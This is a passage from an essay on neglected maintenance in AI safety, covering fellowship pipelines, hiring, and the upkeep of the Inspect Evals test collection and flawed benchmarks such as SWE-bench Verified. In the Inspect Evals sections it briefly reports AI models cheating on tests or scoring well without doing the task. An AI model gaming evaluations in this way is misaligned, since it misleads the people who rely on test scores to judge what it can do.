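| 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.50 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 5.40 | 5.30 |

The careless team's monthly output drops below 0.9 in month four, and its total output falls behind the other team's in month six. Someone who leaves the careless team after five months therefore has a slightly better record, and their successor inherits the worn tools.

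Recovery also looks bad at first. If the careless team starts spending a tenth of its time on upkeep in month seven, its output drops to 0.66, compared with 0.74 if it had carried on as before. Upkeep doesn't pull ahead until month nine, so a manager who checked after a month would conclude that it doesn't work.

The toy model doesn't establish how much upkeep is enough. It sets no upper limit on K, so taken literally it implies that half of all working time should go to upkeep. It also assumes that the team will keep needing its tools. If the team planned to discard them after five months, it would be right to skip upkeep.

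Managers see output but not the work that people skip, so they often misjudge why output rises. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press for more and get six extra hours of production a week from each worker. Two hours come from shorter breaks and less web-surfing, and four come from skipped upkeep. The managers conclude that each worker had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure, and they press harder next time.

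Firms that depend on last-minute rescues make the trap worse by promoting the people who perform them, who then promote others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way.

Their evidence comes from more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and chemicals. In 1991, an internal study at the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants had 10 to 15 percent less uptime. Its mechanics also worked more overtime. A company can therefore spend heavily on maintenance because it does too little prevention, which is another reason to be cautious about the spending figures that Russell and Vinsel cite.

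Du Pont staff built a role-playing game in which planned maintenance first raises costs and then lowers them. About 1,200 people had taken part in workshops based on it by the end of 1992. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 percent, while costs rose by an average of 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 on a fix its members had known how to make for eight years. It stopped the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year.

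Neither case was an experiment. The Du Pont plants that adopted the programme may have had more motivated managers, and from 1996 Lima's workers knew that BP meant to sell or close the refinery, which gave them another reason to improve it. The figures for Lima come from a private communication and from conference papers about the programme.

The cases are also better evidence about delay than about credit. Repenning and Sterman attribute the gains to people learning that they did have time for improvement, and they don't report that either company changed whom it promoted. A team could admire its maintainers and still fall into the trap if its targets were too high.

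If the trap applies to a research field, upkeep should suffer most before deadlines and in groups where people stay only a short time, such as fellowships. Someone who fixes a broken test the night before a release should also get more thanks than someone whose tests never break. Finding that groups with long horizons and little deadline pressure neglect upkeep just as much would count against this explanation. Researchers might also replace their tools before the neglect causes them problems, so it would help to know how long people keep using a test after its first release.

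## Who is trained and hired

Fellowships lasting a few months are the main way into AI safety, and most train researchers. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Topaz et al., 2026) describes the usual route. It starts with an introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation, followed by ARENA, which teaches practical machine-learning skills. Next comes a mentored project at SPAR, a large research training programme, and then a more selective fellowship such as MATS. Those who complete these steps apply for junior research posts.

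These programmes are hard to get into. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, says it received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Citing her own unpublished research, Zurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

Fellowships help newcomers get hired because they give a known researcher several months to watch them work. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025 and found that the most persuasive evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. Publications and interviews were much less persuasive, and academic references hardly counted, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".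 MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took part in its fellowship before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, although Zurek suspects that short or remote programmes do worse.

People who want to manage staff, run programmes or organise events have no such route. Topaz and colleagues call them generalists, who include recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. A would-be generalist typically runs a strong university group and then hopes for a job in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for AI safety. Topaz and colleagues estimated that the two programmes with places for field-builders led to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

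### What the counts include

In August 2025, Chris Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of them accepted more than 2 percent of applicants. Clay, who had struggled to find a way into the field after a fellowship for school-leavers, had spent about 30 hours on the question and warned that there was very little data on what the field needed.

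Topaz and colleagues gave fuller estimates in April 2026:

| | Researchers | Generalists and others |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship programmes | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 |
| People already in the field | a few thousand | a few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a post | dozens | often 0–5 |

The figure for research fellows combines public and private information and is projected from data that ends in late 2024. It also covers very different programmes, and SPAR's latest round alone would supply at least a fifth of the total. Someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer may be counted twice, so the figure is safer to read as a count of places rather than people.

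The non-research column includes journalists, start-up founders, communicators, university organisers and people going into government jobs in Washington and Brussels. Policy researchers, such as fellows at the think tank GovAI, are in the research column. Zurek counted policy and governance programmes separately, found 15 to 20, and guessed that they train several hundred people a year. The imbalance would therefore look smaller if all policy training were counted as non-research.

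Training programmes have about seven or eight research fellows for every other fellow, close to the ratio Topaz and colleagues give for people already working in the field. The programmes are therefore roughly reproducing the present workforce. This is a problem only if the field needs a different mix, and job vacancies are the best evidence that it does.

Topaz and colleagues found that an advertisement for a non-research post often attracts hundreds of applications but no more than five people who meet the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. The shortage is in jobs such as programme management, where they think someone needs to know the field well to spot good opportunities. They exclude accountants, lawyers and personnel managers, whom organisations can usually hire from outside the field.

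This evidence is anecdotal. It comes from organisations in the writers' own networks, which they don't name because they hadn't asked permission to discuss recent hiring. The post is still better informed than most, since they had talked to about 30 senior people over six months. But they were also arguing for their own solution, because the same post announced the Generator Residency, a new training programme for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre.

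Other hiring managers gave a more mixed account in 2026 interviews conducted by two people who were themselves trying to move into the field. One manager routinely found at least 20 applicants in each round who looked ready for the next stage. Another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. How many applicants are "qualified" depends on what an employer asks for and how well it can recognise experience from other fields.

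Employers receive hundreds of applications for generalist jobs and reject nearly all of them, which counts against the idea that low prestige keeps people from applying. Low prestige could still put off the people employers want, who already know the field. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told 80,000 Hours for *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) that research managers are hard to find partly because people drawn to AI safety generally want to be researchers themselves. That preference may have nothing to do with prestige.

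### What employers told MATS

MATS had asked employers about their needs once before, in early 2024, when yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. The team described three types of people. "Connectors" produce new ideas that link theory with experiments. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from each one. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects.

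AI companies mostly wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff prioritised amplifiers, and smaller ones wanted iterators who could pursue the founder's ideas. Hardly anyone wanted another connector unless the person had an excellent record. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

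Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become connectors. yams and colleagues also remarked that being able to give a complete account of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe seemed to bring high status, although such accounts are very hard to get right. This is the closest the hiring evidence comes to supporting the critics, since it describes work that brings esteem and attracts more people than employers will hire. But it is a passing impression, it compares grand theories with experiments and management, and nobody asked the interviewees about maintenance.

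A reader of the study fairly objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A group built around one person's research programme has little use for a second, even if the field would benefit from one. Low demand for new theorists therefore doesn't show that their work is unimportant, just as low status wouldn't show that maintenance is unimportant.

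By the end of 2025, the employers Teichman interviewed were most worried about a shortage of senior researchers. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations hired people who needed almost no supervision, and promising newcomers couldn't get the experience that would make them senior. Employers still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer juniors to do technical work, and demand for amplifiers was growing.

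In less than two years, employers' predictions about the outlook for people with new ideas improved a good deal. But these employers were under pressure to hire for current problems, and neither study recorded whether they later hired the people they said they wanted. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up.

The reports on hiring also depend heavily on each other. 80,000 Hours got its list of neglected roles from Kidd, who helped edit both MATS studies. Zurek relied on MATS and on Topaz and colleagues, and received comments on her draft from Kidd and Neav Topaz. She had been in AI safety for four months when she wrote it, and she warns that the whole literature rests on a few people who publish a lot. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Experienced managers may well be scarce, but most of the evidence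 for this comes from a handful of people with similar contacts.

### Clay's feedback loop

Clay argued that the imbalance in training sustains itself. Fellowships choose people for their research ability, and those who get in are especially likely to stay in the field. When an organisation needs a manager or a policy advocate, most of the people it trusts are former research fellows. Newcomers see who gets the jobs and conclude that research is the way in. Thousands then apply for research fellowships, while very few write to organisations to offer other skills.

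Clay thinks the present system puts people in jobs that use their second-best abilities. Someone better at research than 94 percent of applicants may not get a fellowship, but could easily be better than 99 percent at advocacy. That person may never enter the field, and the advocacy job goes to a slightly better researcher who is worse at advocacy.

Clay illustrated how hiring managers contribute by imagining two applicants for a senior management post. The first did MATS, became a researcher and rose to manage other researchers. The second took a business degree, managed teams at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought many employers would prefer the first because MATS looks like proof of commitment, even if the second had made great efforts to get involved.

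A commenter with long experience of hiring in the field said they would pick the researcher, but for a different reason. They had taught technical people to be adequate managers, but had found it impossible to teach a career manager enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed and described teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at a charity, all of whom dropped out.

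If they are right, it makes sense to train researchers first and turn some of them into managers later, and the shortage of programmes for generalists is not a serious problem. But both offered only personal experience, and others disagree. Kidd says that people often make excellent research managers without being great researchers, and he considers project managers and executive coaches good candidates. yams and colleagues found in 2024 that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers with little previous exposure to AI safety. The two sides probably have different jobs in mind. Someone who decides which experiments to fund needs much more technical judgement than someone who makes sure that the people running them get regular feedback.

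The experienced commenter also conceded part of Clay's point. They had hired several people who looked less committed on paper than either imaginary applicant, and thought that a reviewer who didn't know how to read those CVs might have rejected two or three of the four who came to mind. Employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like, but they can overlook an equally impressive achievement that is unfamiliar to them. This could happen to someone whose main achievement was keeping a testing system reliable for three years.

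In these replies, the commenter guessed that leadership and strategy have the highest status in AI safety, that government and policy expertise also ranks high, and that management and communications rank lower than they should, probably because technical people underestimate them. Zurek's impression, by contrast, is that the field rewards researchers more than anyone else, including the leaders of its organisations. She counts pay and risk as well as prestige, so a founder could be highly esteemed and still be worse rewarded than a researcher with a safe, well-paid job.

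An older online debate among effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, contains clearer testimony. One research manager wrote that deep-thinking researchers have far higher status than managers and organisers, and that many people stick with research despite being obviously better at operations. He had done so himself for a while. But a colleague who had spent four years as chief operating officer of the same organisation doubted that operations work had much extra impact, because good staff were relatively easy to find.

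I take all this as moderate evidence that research has higher status than day-to-day management and operations, but not as good evidence that it has higher status than everything else. What these people describe doesn't fit a single ranking with theorists at the top and everyone practical at the bottom, because leaders and policy experts also seem to have high status.

There are also reasons other than prestige to train researchers. Another reader of Clay's post pointed out that a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas poor operations work can seriously harm an organisation. That makes employers reluctant to let beginners practise on operations work. Ensmenger pointed out that maintaining live software carries the same risk. A field could therefore admire its maintainers and still find it hard to let a trainee work on the system that everyone else depends on.

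### Generalists and maintainers are different people

The figures so far compare researchers with generalists, so they can't be used to compare new work with maintenance.

Many generalists create new things, such as organisations or fellowships. An engineer who repairs evaluation software, by contrast, usually counts as technical staff and may have entered the field through a research fellowship. If the field trained 2,000 more generalists and they all founded organisations, the shortage of generalists would end, but there would be much more maintenance work to do.

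Someone who can build a new evaluation can usually repair an old one, so a shortage of maintainers would have more to do with what researchers choose to do and what their employers ask of them than with ability. Management is different, because a career manager may never acquire a researcher's technical judgement. Credit could matter more for maintainers than it does for managers.

Fellowships may still steer people away from upkeep because they are short. The research phase of MATS lasted ten weeks in 2024. A fellow who spends it on a new experiment can leave with a result and a mentor's recommendation, but one who spends it making someone else's test more reliable may leave before anybody benefits. A mentor who saw that work could still praise it. The same problem with short stays appears in Repenning and Sterman's model, but nobody has compared what happens to the two kinds of fellow afterwards.

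Some hiring practices leave room for maintenance work, however. yams and colleagues suggested judging iterators by their papers or by their GitHub commits, the public record of changes a programmer makes to shared code. Commits record repairs as well as new features, so someone who spent a year fixing other people's software would have plenty to show an employer who looked at commits.

Teichman's interviewees also said that fellows seldom learn to navigate a large existing codebase, understand it quickly and coordinate changes with other people. Some employers suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases, where they could practise by proposing changes for others to review. This resembles Russell and Vinsel's idea that engineering students should update old code for their final projects. Such practice would teach the skills that maintenance requires,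 and these employers suggested it because they needed those skills, whatever they thought of the status of the work.

### Engineers, security staff and analysts

In 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* to persuade strong software engineers that safety research needed them even if they had no research background. It is useful now mainly as evidence that people in the field once felt they had to make that case.

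By 2024, virtually every safety role at the AI companies demanded very strong software skills, yams and colleagues found. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team complained that the study still gave too little weight to research engineers. This person wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team's paper identifying millions of concepts inside one of the company's models, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without engineers solving very hard problems. The paper's contributions statement has a separate heading for infrastructure and tooling, so engineers can get named credit for building tools, at least when those tools lead to a discovery.

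Experience has since become more important. Teichman found that senior engineers get much more from AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code that someone else later has to rewrite. If AI tools make code easy to produce but experienced people have to clean it up, there will be more maintenance to do, and employers will want to train fewer beginners to do it.

Teichman also found that the big AI companies separate research from implementation, which means turning a safety idea into something that works in a product. Implementers have to reduce harmful answers without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems. Counts of fellowships and outside applicants therefore miss some of the people most likely to maintain safeguards, and companies may have people to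 do this work even if there are no fellowships for it.

Security is the clearest case of maintenance work that is in great demand. Zurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies called for information-security skills. The board's staff choose which jobs to list, so this share doesn't measure hiring as a whole. She found very few AI safety programmes that train people for security, but the wider technology industry trains many people for it, which gives newcomers another way in.

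AI companies are also competing for counter-intelligence specialists. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, citing the analysts Revelio Labs, reports that Anthropic recruited nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's number rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

Advertised pay gives a rough comparison with research. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo collected pay figures for alignment and risk research, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) listed several other safety jobs. The table also includes the security jobs from Dagens PS and the jobs Kairos advertised in 2026.

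| Post | Employer | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher on reducing risks from advanced AI | OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 |
| Alignment research engineer or scientist | Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Senior security investigator | OpenAI | $230,400–$500,000 |
| Security engineer who looks for listening devices in data centres | Anthropic | about $320,000–$405,000 |
| Data scientist on the safety team | OpenAI | up to $325,000 |
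| Analyst who enforces safety rules | Anthropic | up to $285,000 |
| Head of a training programme | Kairos | $140,000–$270,000, depending on location |
| Generalist | Kairos | $105,000–$200,000, depending on location |

The top salary for protecting a company's secrets is as high as the top salary for alignment research, which suggests that AI companies value at least some protective work. The analyst who enforces safety rules, a job that includes protecting children from abuse of the product, can earn only a little over half as much as Anthropic's best-paid alignment researchers, but the two jobs need different skills. Kairos pays less, but it is a non-profit, so its salaries are little evidence of how AI companies value organisers.

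These are also advertised ranges, mostly reported second-hand, and several include only the upper limit. Two of the employers add shares or bonuses that could easily be worth more than the pay differences between posts. I wouldn't infer from the table which posts are held in higher esteem.

Job titles are even less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has advertised for a senior software engineer on its chemical and biological team and an engineering lead for its work on how AI influences people. Either could spend the year designing new tests or keeping old ones running. Research jobs are mixed as well. According to Segye Ilbo, Anthropic's alignment researchers look for worrying behaviour in models before release and check whether existing defences still work, and the second task looks a lot like maintenance.

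Segye Ilbo and InternetUA both report LinkedIn's claim that demand for AI safety workers rose by 91 percent in a year. That figure is broader still, covering everything from technical research to policy and the installation of safety systems in products. A count that separated the people who maintain evaluations and safeguards from those who design them would be far more useful than any of these figures, but Zurek couldn't find a reliable recent estimate even of how many people work in AI safety altogether.

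Some organisations that run evaluations report being short of people. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find enough staff. It had 35 employees and wanted to be many times larger. Some of its posts paid up to $503,000, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026), which relayed the interview. Barnes said there was far more work to do than METR could cover, which is one of the better pieces of evidence that important work is going undone. But she blamed a lack of suitable people. A lack of prestige is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since METR offers high pay and independent testing of new models is among the field's more visible jobs.

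### The Generator Residency and other remedies

The Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026, was the most direct response to the shortage of generalists. Residents spent the first few weeks learning about the field and pitching projects, then worked on projects for about three months with a budget and experienced advisers. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted jobs would be working full-time within a year of the programme's end.

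*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists the first cohort's projects. Two residents organised a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another invited 40 champion debaters to a weekend about AI risk. Several people worked on recruiting, university groups or support for founders. Matthew Kenney built tools for research into whether AI models have welfare, and Andrew Wei worked on recruitment and strategy for METR.

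Most of these projects start something new, but a few residents did work closer to maintenance. Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran proofread a long report by the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI's development, looked for bugs on its website and checked some of its modelling by hand. Eliana Du assisted the head of a team at Constellation, partly by dealing with her email. But a programme that asks people to pitch projects and finish them in three months will favour new projects. It gives generalists a way to prove themselves as researchers do, by producing something new under their own name.

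Some of the projects have continued. In November, Larkin (2026), who keeps the *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, listed two new programmes that came out of the residency. One, M3, is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, so it addresses one of the gaps Zurek identified. The other, the Longitude DC Intensive, introduces technical people to policy work in Washington. A third project, Talent Commons, is a shared database of applicants and programme participants that Kairos is testing with other organisations. It could help employers find good people they don't already know.

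Kairos calls the first cohort successful but has published no figures on how many residents found jobs. The organisers' own deadline for that isn't until August 2027. Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs in AI safety after any of its programmes, using an AI agent to search for them and then checking each case by hand. That total includes people from its much larger research and university programmes, and some of them would have entered the field anyway.

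Other organisations have followed. MATS has opened a track for founders and field-builders, and SPAR has added projects for generalists. In London, Gen Stream offers a programme for people at an earlier stage than the residency accepts, although its organisers warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply. Kairos now has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and plans to grow from 12 staff to 18 by the end of 2026. Within months of Topaz and colleagues' post, money and new places were going to work that its advocates had described as overlooked. Even if generalists had low status, funders backed them once someone argued that they were scarce.

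One resident liked the programme but left worried about maintenance, meaning the work of keeping people effective after they join. The resident had seen a lot of burnout over the summer and had noticed that some senior people were superb in an emergency but unreliable about ordinary follow-through. Funders are much more likely to notice another cohort of thirty newcomers than one person who has done good work for five years because of a decent manager and a job that suits them. If that is right, the new programmes could fill more jobs without improving the work that keeps people in them, and counting placements a year after each cohort would not reveal the problem.

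## Who maintains shared evaluation code

Researchers can often download a test for an AI model instead of writing one. Inspect Evals, one of the largest public collections, held more than 120 evaluations by May 2026. Some ask graduate-level science questions, while others check whether a model can hack into a computer system or will carry out harmful requests. A small team, mostly part-time contractors, has maintained the collection. The team's papers and funding requests describe the work and who pays for it.

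Inspect is a harness, the software that runs tests on a model. Inspect Evals is a set of tests that run on Inspect, with their questions and scoring rules. People often confuse the two. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lead the development of Inspect, but the institute hired an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, to maintain Inspect Evals. Jay Bailey, the project's head of technology and standards, called the structure "pretty confusing" in an online comment.

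### From examples to a public library

UK AISI released the Inspect framework in May 2024. *About the Register*, which explains later changes to the Inspect Evals project, dates that collection of evaluations to the same month, when it was a handful of examples of what the framework could do. AISI announced Inspect Evals on 13 November 2024. By then the collection had dozens of evaluations, and AISI had two partners, Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research.

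The purpose of Inspect Evals was to stop organisations repeating each other's work. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that many had written private versions of the same benchmarks, so nobody outside could check the code. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps, were especially slow to set up. Inspect Evals let people run them with a single command.

The collection grew to more than 70 evaluations by mid-2025 and more than 90 by September. Arcadia Impact had managed it under contract to AISI since January 2025. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for coordinating volunteers. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI.

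### Turning a paper into a working test

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), Abbas, Waggoner and Olive of Arcadia Impact described the project's first eight months. They usually started with code that researchers had written for a single paper. The code often had bugs, and the papers left out details needed to repeat the test, such as the model's exact settings.

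Volunteers did much of the conversion. Arcadia Impact organised them into groups of five to ten engineers, who worked for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering what the test measured, how it would score answers and how to check the result, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteer then wrote the code and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must approve before it enters the shared collection.

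Besides checking for crashes, reviewers read the records of test runs to make sure a good model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look incapable. They also looked for models that scored well without doing the task.

The converted test then had to reproduce the original paper's scores to within 5 percent. Results often fell outside that range because the paper hadn't reported its settings, and someone had to track down the cause of the difference. Contributors were supposed to run the whole test when they could afford to, but often ran a random sample instead that cost no more than $100 or covered 10 to 20 percent of the questions.

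This check is weak when the sample is small. Suppose the published score is 60 percent, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and a volunteer runs 100 questions. Even a perfect conversion would fail about three times in ten by chance, and one with a fault that lowers scores by 8 points would pass about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, a perfect conversion would almost never fail and the faulty one would pass only about 3 percent of the time, but the run would cost ten times as much.

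Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Abbas and colleagues adopted a rule for deciding how many times to repeat a test. They ran 100 questions ten times each and measured the variance in a single question's score between runs (W) and the variance in average scores between questions (B). K repeats are enough once W/K is much smaller than B.

Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 50 easier questions correctly and a 10 percent chance on each of 50 harder ones. Then W is 0.09 and B is 0.16. Running each question once gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Five runs reduce it to 4.2, but ten only reduce it to 4.1, so the last five runs are mostly a waste of money.

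They also recommended comparing two models question by question. Suppose one model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 55. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points and could easily be chance. But if the models disagreed on only 11 questions, with the first correct on nine and the second on two, comparing them question by question shrinks the margin to about 6 points, so the first model is probably better. Both methods get more information from existing tests.

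After a test enters the collection, maintainers have to keep its scores comparable while they change it. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, each test has a label such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change might alter scores, and the letter changes when users may have to alter the commands that run the test.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows why the number matters with the example of MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026 the maintainers removed a whale-recognition competition because its data was no longer available. A week later they raised a time limit to six minutes, which could help any model score higher.

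The guide illustrates the effect with made-up scores. An older model scores 90.9 percent before the time limit changes and a newer one scores 95.5 percent afterward, a gap of 4.6 points. The gap is 3.5 points when both models are run on the new version and 3.1 when both are run on the old one. About a quarter to a third of the apparent progress therefore came from the maintainers' change to the time limit. The only remedy is to rerun one of the models, which can be expensive, so every repair to a popular test creates work for the people who use it.

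### Funding the maintainers

By September 2025 the collection was growing faster than the team. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to increase its funding from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3. AISI's budget was tight, and the new contract also had to cover value-added tax, so the team got enough for 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months.

Arcadia Impact then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors give selected experts money to distribute as grants. The extra money would bring its budget for the three months to £90,000 and pay for the staff it had wanted.

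At that rate, the six-person Inspect Evals team would have cost about £360,000 (roughly $490,000) a year, close to the top salary Anthropic has advertised for a single alignment researcher. Some of the six had ten or twenty years' experience in software. Only Bailey was to work full-time. One engineer planned to spend four to eight hours a week on Inspect Evals while also working for Anthropic, and another had a senior job at an Australian bank.

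The case to donors rested on the collection's users, who included AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some of them used it when testing models before release. A member of AISI's cyber team said that CAISI had based its own version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. Shared use made the maintainers' work more valuable, but it also meant that one mistake could spread to several organisations, a risk that Abbas and colleagues acknowledged.

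Six people at AISI and two at CAISI had recently sent detailed feedback. Some didn't trust the code and ran their own checks, repeating others' work. Some tests crashed, and others failed unnoticed because tools were badly configured or models cheated. When Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets, moved to version 4.0.0 of its software, some evaluations stopped working. Users also wanted to change settings without rewriting the code and to run hundreds of tests at once.

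Arcadia Impact expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer bug reports and review code promptly. Most of the improvements users wanted would have to wait. It warned that without the donation, it might have to stop most reviews and bug fixes.

This is some of the best available evidence that useful maintenance has gone undone, because it identifies both the work and the people who wanted it. But it comes from an organisation asking for money, and some of its supporting statements were more positive. One contributor said reviews usually came within 24 hours, and another had five of six pull requests reviewed within three working days. Reviewing contributions quickly may have left maintainers little time for the repairs that other users wanted.

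Donors gave the $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research contributed $10,000 and said that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the final $20,000. He wrote that evaluations weren't his field but that people often neglect open-source tools.

These donors and the AISI researchers who praised the maintainers in the proposal respected the work, but respect from its users hadn't brought the project secure funding. AISI reduced the team's capacity because of its budget and a tax, so low status is not an obvious explanation for the shortage. Low status might still have influenced which projects AISI chose to protect, but the proposal doesn't describe that decision.

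### Why outside code became unwelcome

At first, anyone could contribute to Inspect Evals, but since 8 May 2026 it has not accepted code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and list its location in a short entry in a public register.

The maintainers gave two reasons. Different evaluations needed different versions of the same supporting software, so adding or updating one evaluation could break another. Users also wanted reliable tests, but thorough checks on every submission would take too long and discourage contributors. The maintainers noted that Helm, a tool for installing software, had moved to a similar register when its own shared collection grew too large.

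An entry in the register refers to one exact version of the author's code. Inspect Evals automatically checks that this version exists and that the entry doesn't duplicate another. An AI model then looks for signs that the test won't run, that its description is wrong or that the code might steal passwords. These checks are much lighter than the old reviews. The maintainers plan to publish more information about each test's quality and let users decide how much it matters to them.

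After the ban on new evaluations, Inspect Evals' revised *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited outsiders to fix bugs and promised a review within a couple of days. By 23 November 2026, however, only people approved in advance could submit pull requests, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026), the page for that day's release. The page asked anyone else who found a fault to report it and upload records of the test run, so that the maintainers could judge how serious it was.

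The notice doesn't explain the new rule, but a likely reason is the time it takes to review code. AI tools can now produce a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as long as before, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). The Inspect Evals guide already required people to check AI-written code themselves and answer reviewers in their own words. A good report with records attached may now be more useful to a maintainer than a stranger's fix, because the maintainer can have an AI tool write the fix but still needs evidence that something is wrong.

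The project had more offers of contributions than it could review, which would be surprising if people avoided this work because it carried little prestige. Part of the attraction was credit. GitHub lists visibility and career benefits among the reasons people contribute to well-known projects. Someone who adds an evaluation is named as a contributor to software that AISI uses, while a reviewer who spends a day finding mistakes in that evaluation has less to show for it. The project was short of reviewers, which fits the critics' claim better than a general shortage of engineers would. But reviewers also need more experience and cost money, so they would probably be scarcer than contributors even if both roles had equal prestige.

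The register moves upkeep to the authors, some of whom will have moved on to another paper. Arcadia Impact had said in its appeal to donors that without Inspect Evals, people would have to rely on unmaintained research code in separate repositories, and some may now have to. Referring to an exact version keeps the code from changing, but a company can still withdraw the model that a test uses to score answers.

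### Faults in four well-known tests

Some of the best-known measures of AI progress have had serious faults:

| Measure | Released | Corrected or audited | Who did it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | OpenAI, which had released it | At least 59.4 percent of 138 audited problems had flawed tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 2026 | OpenAI; Scale AI had released it | About 30 percent of tasks were broken |
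| FrontierMath | November 2024 | June 2026 | Epoch AI, which had released it | 42 percent of problems had errors |
| METR's time horizons, version 1.1 | January 2026 | March 2026 | METR, which had released it | Values for recent models were up to 20 percent too high |

SWE-bench Verified is itself a repaired version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in public software and tests check their fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the original problems. They found about 68 percent unsuitable, often because the instructions were vague or the tests could reject a correct fix. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified.

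In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them had tests that rejected correct answers. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that weren't in the instructions, and in another 18.8 percent they checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

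The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because they looked suspicious. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score as low as 83.6 percent, while one that remembered the expected answers could score higher, so scores near the top would be a poor guide to which model was the better programmer.

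FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's correction reduced the benchmark's hardest tier from 50 problems to 43, so scores from before and after June 2026 aren't directly comparable. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The largest correction to this measure lowered one model's time horizon from five hours to four. People use these numbers to predict when AI will be able to do dangerous things, so a modest error can matter a good deal.

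Some of these faults were there from the start. A wrong answer key, for example, needs repair but doesn't result from neglect. SWE-bench Verified had both kinds of fault, since its unfair tests were there at release and its tasks leaked into training data over time. Better checking before release could have prevented the unfair tests, and more maintenance could have caught them sooner. The table is therefore evidence of too little checking overall, and only partly of too little maintenance.

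### Why nobody found the faults sooner

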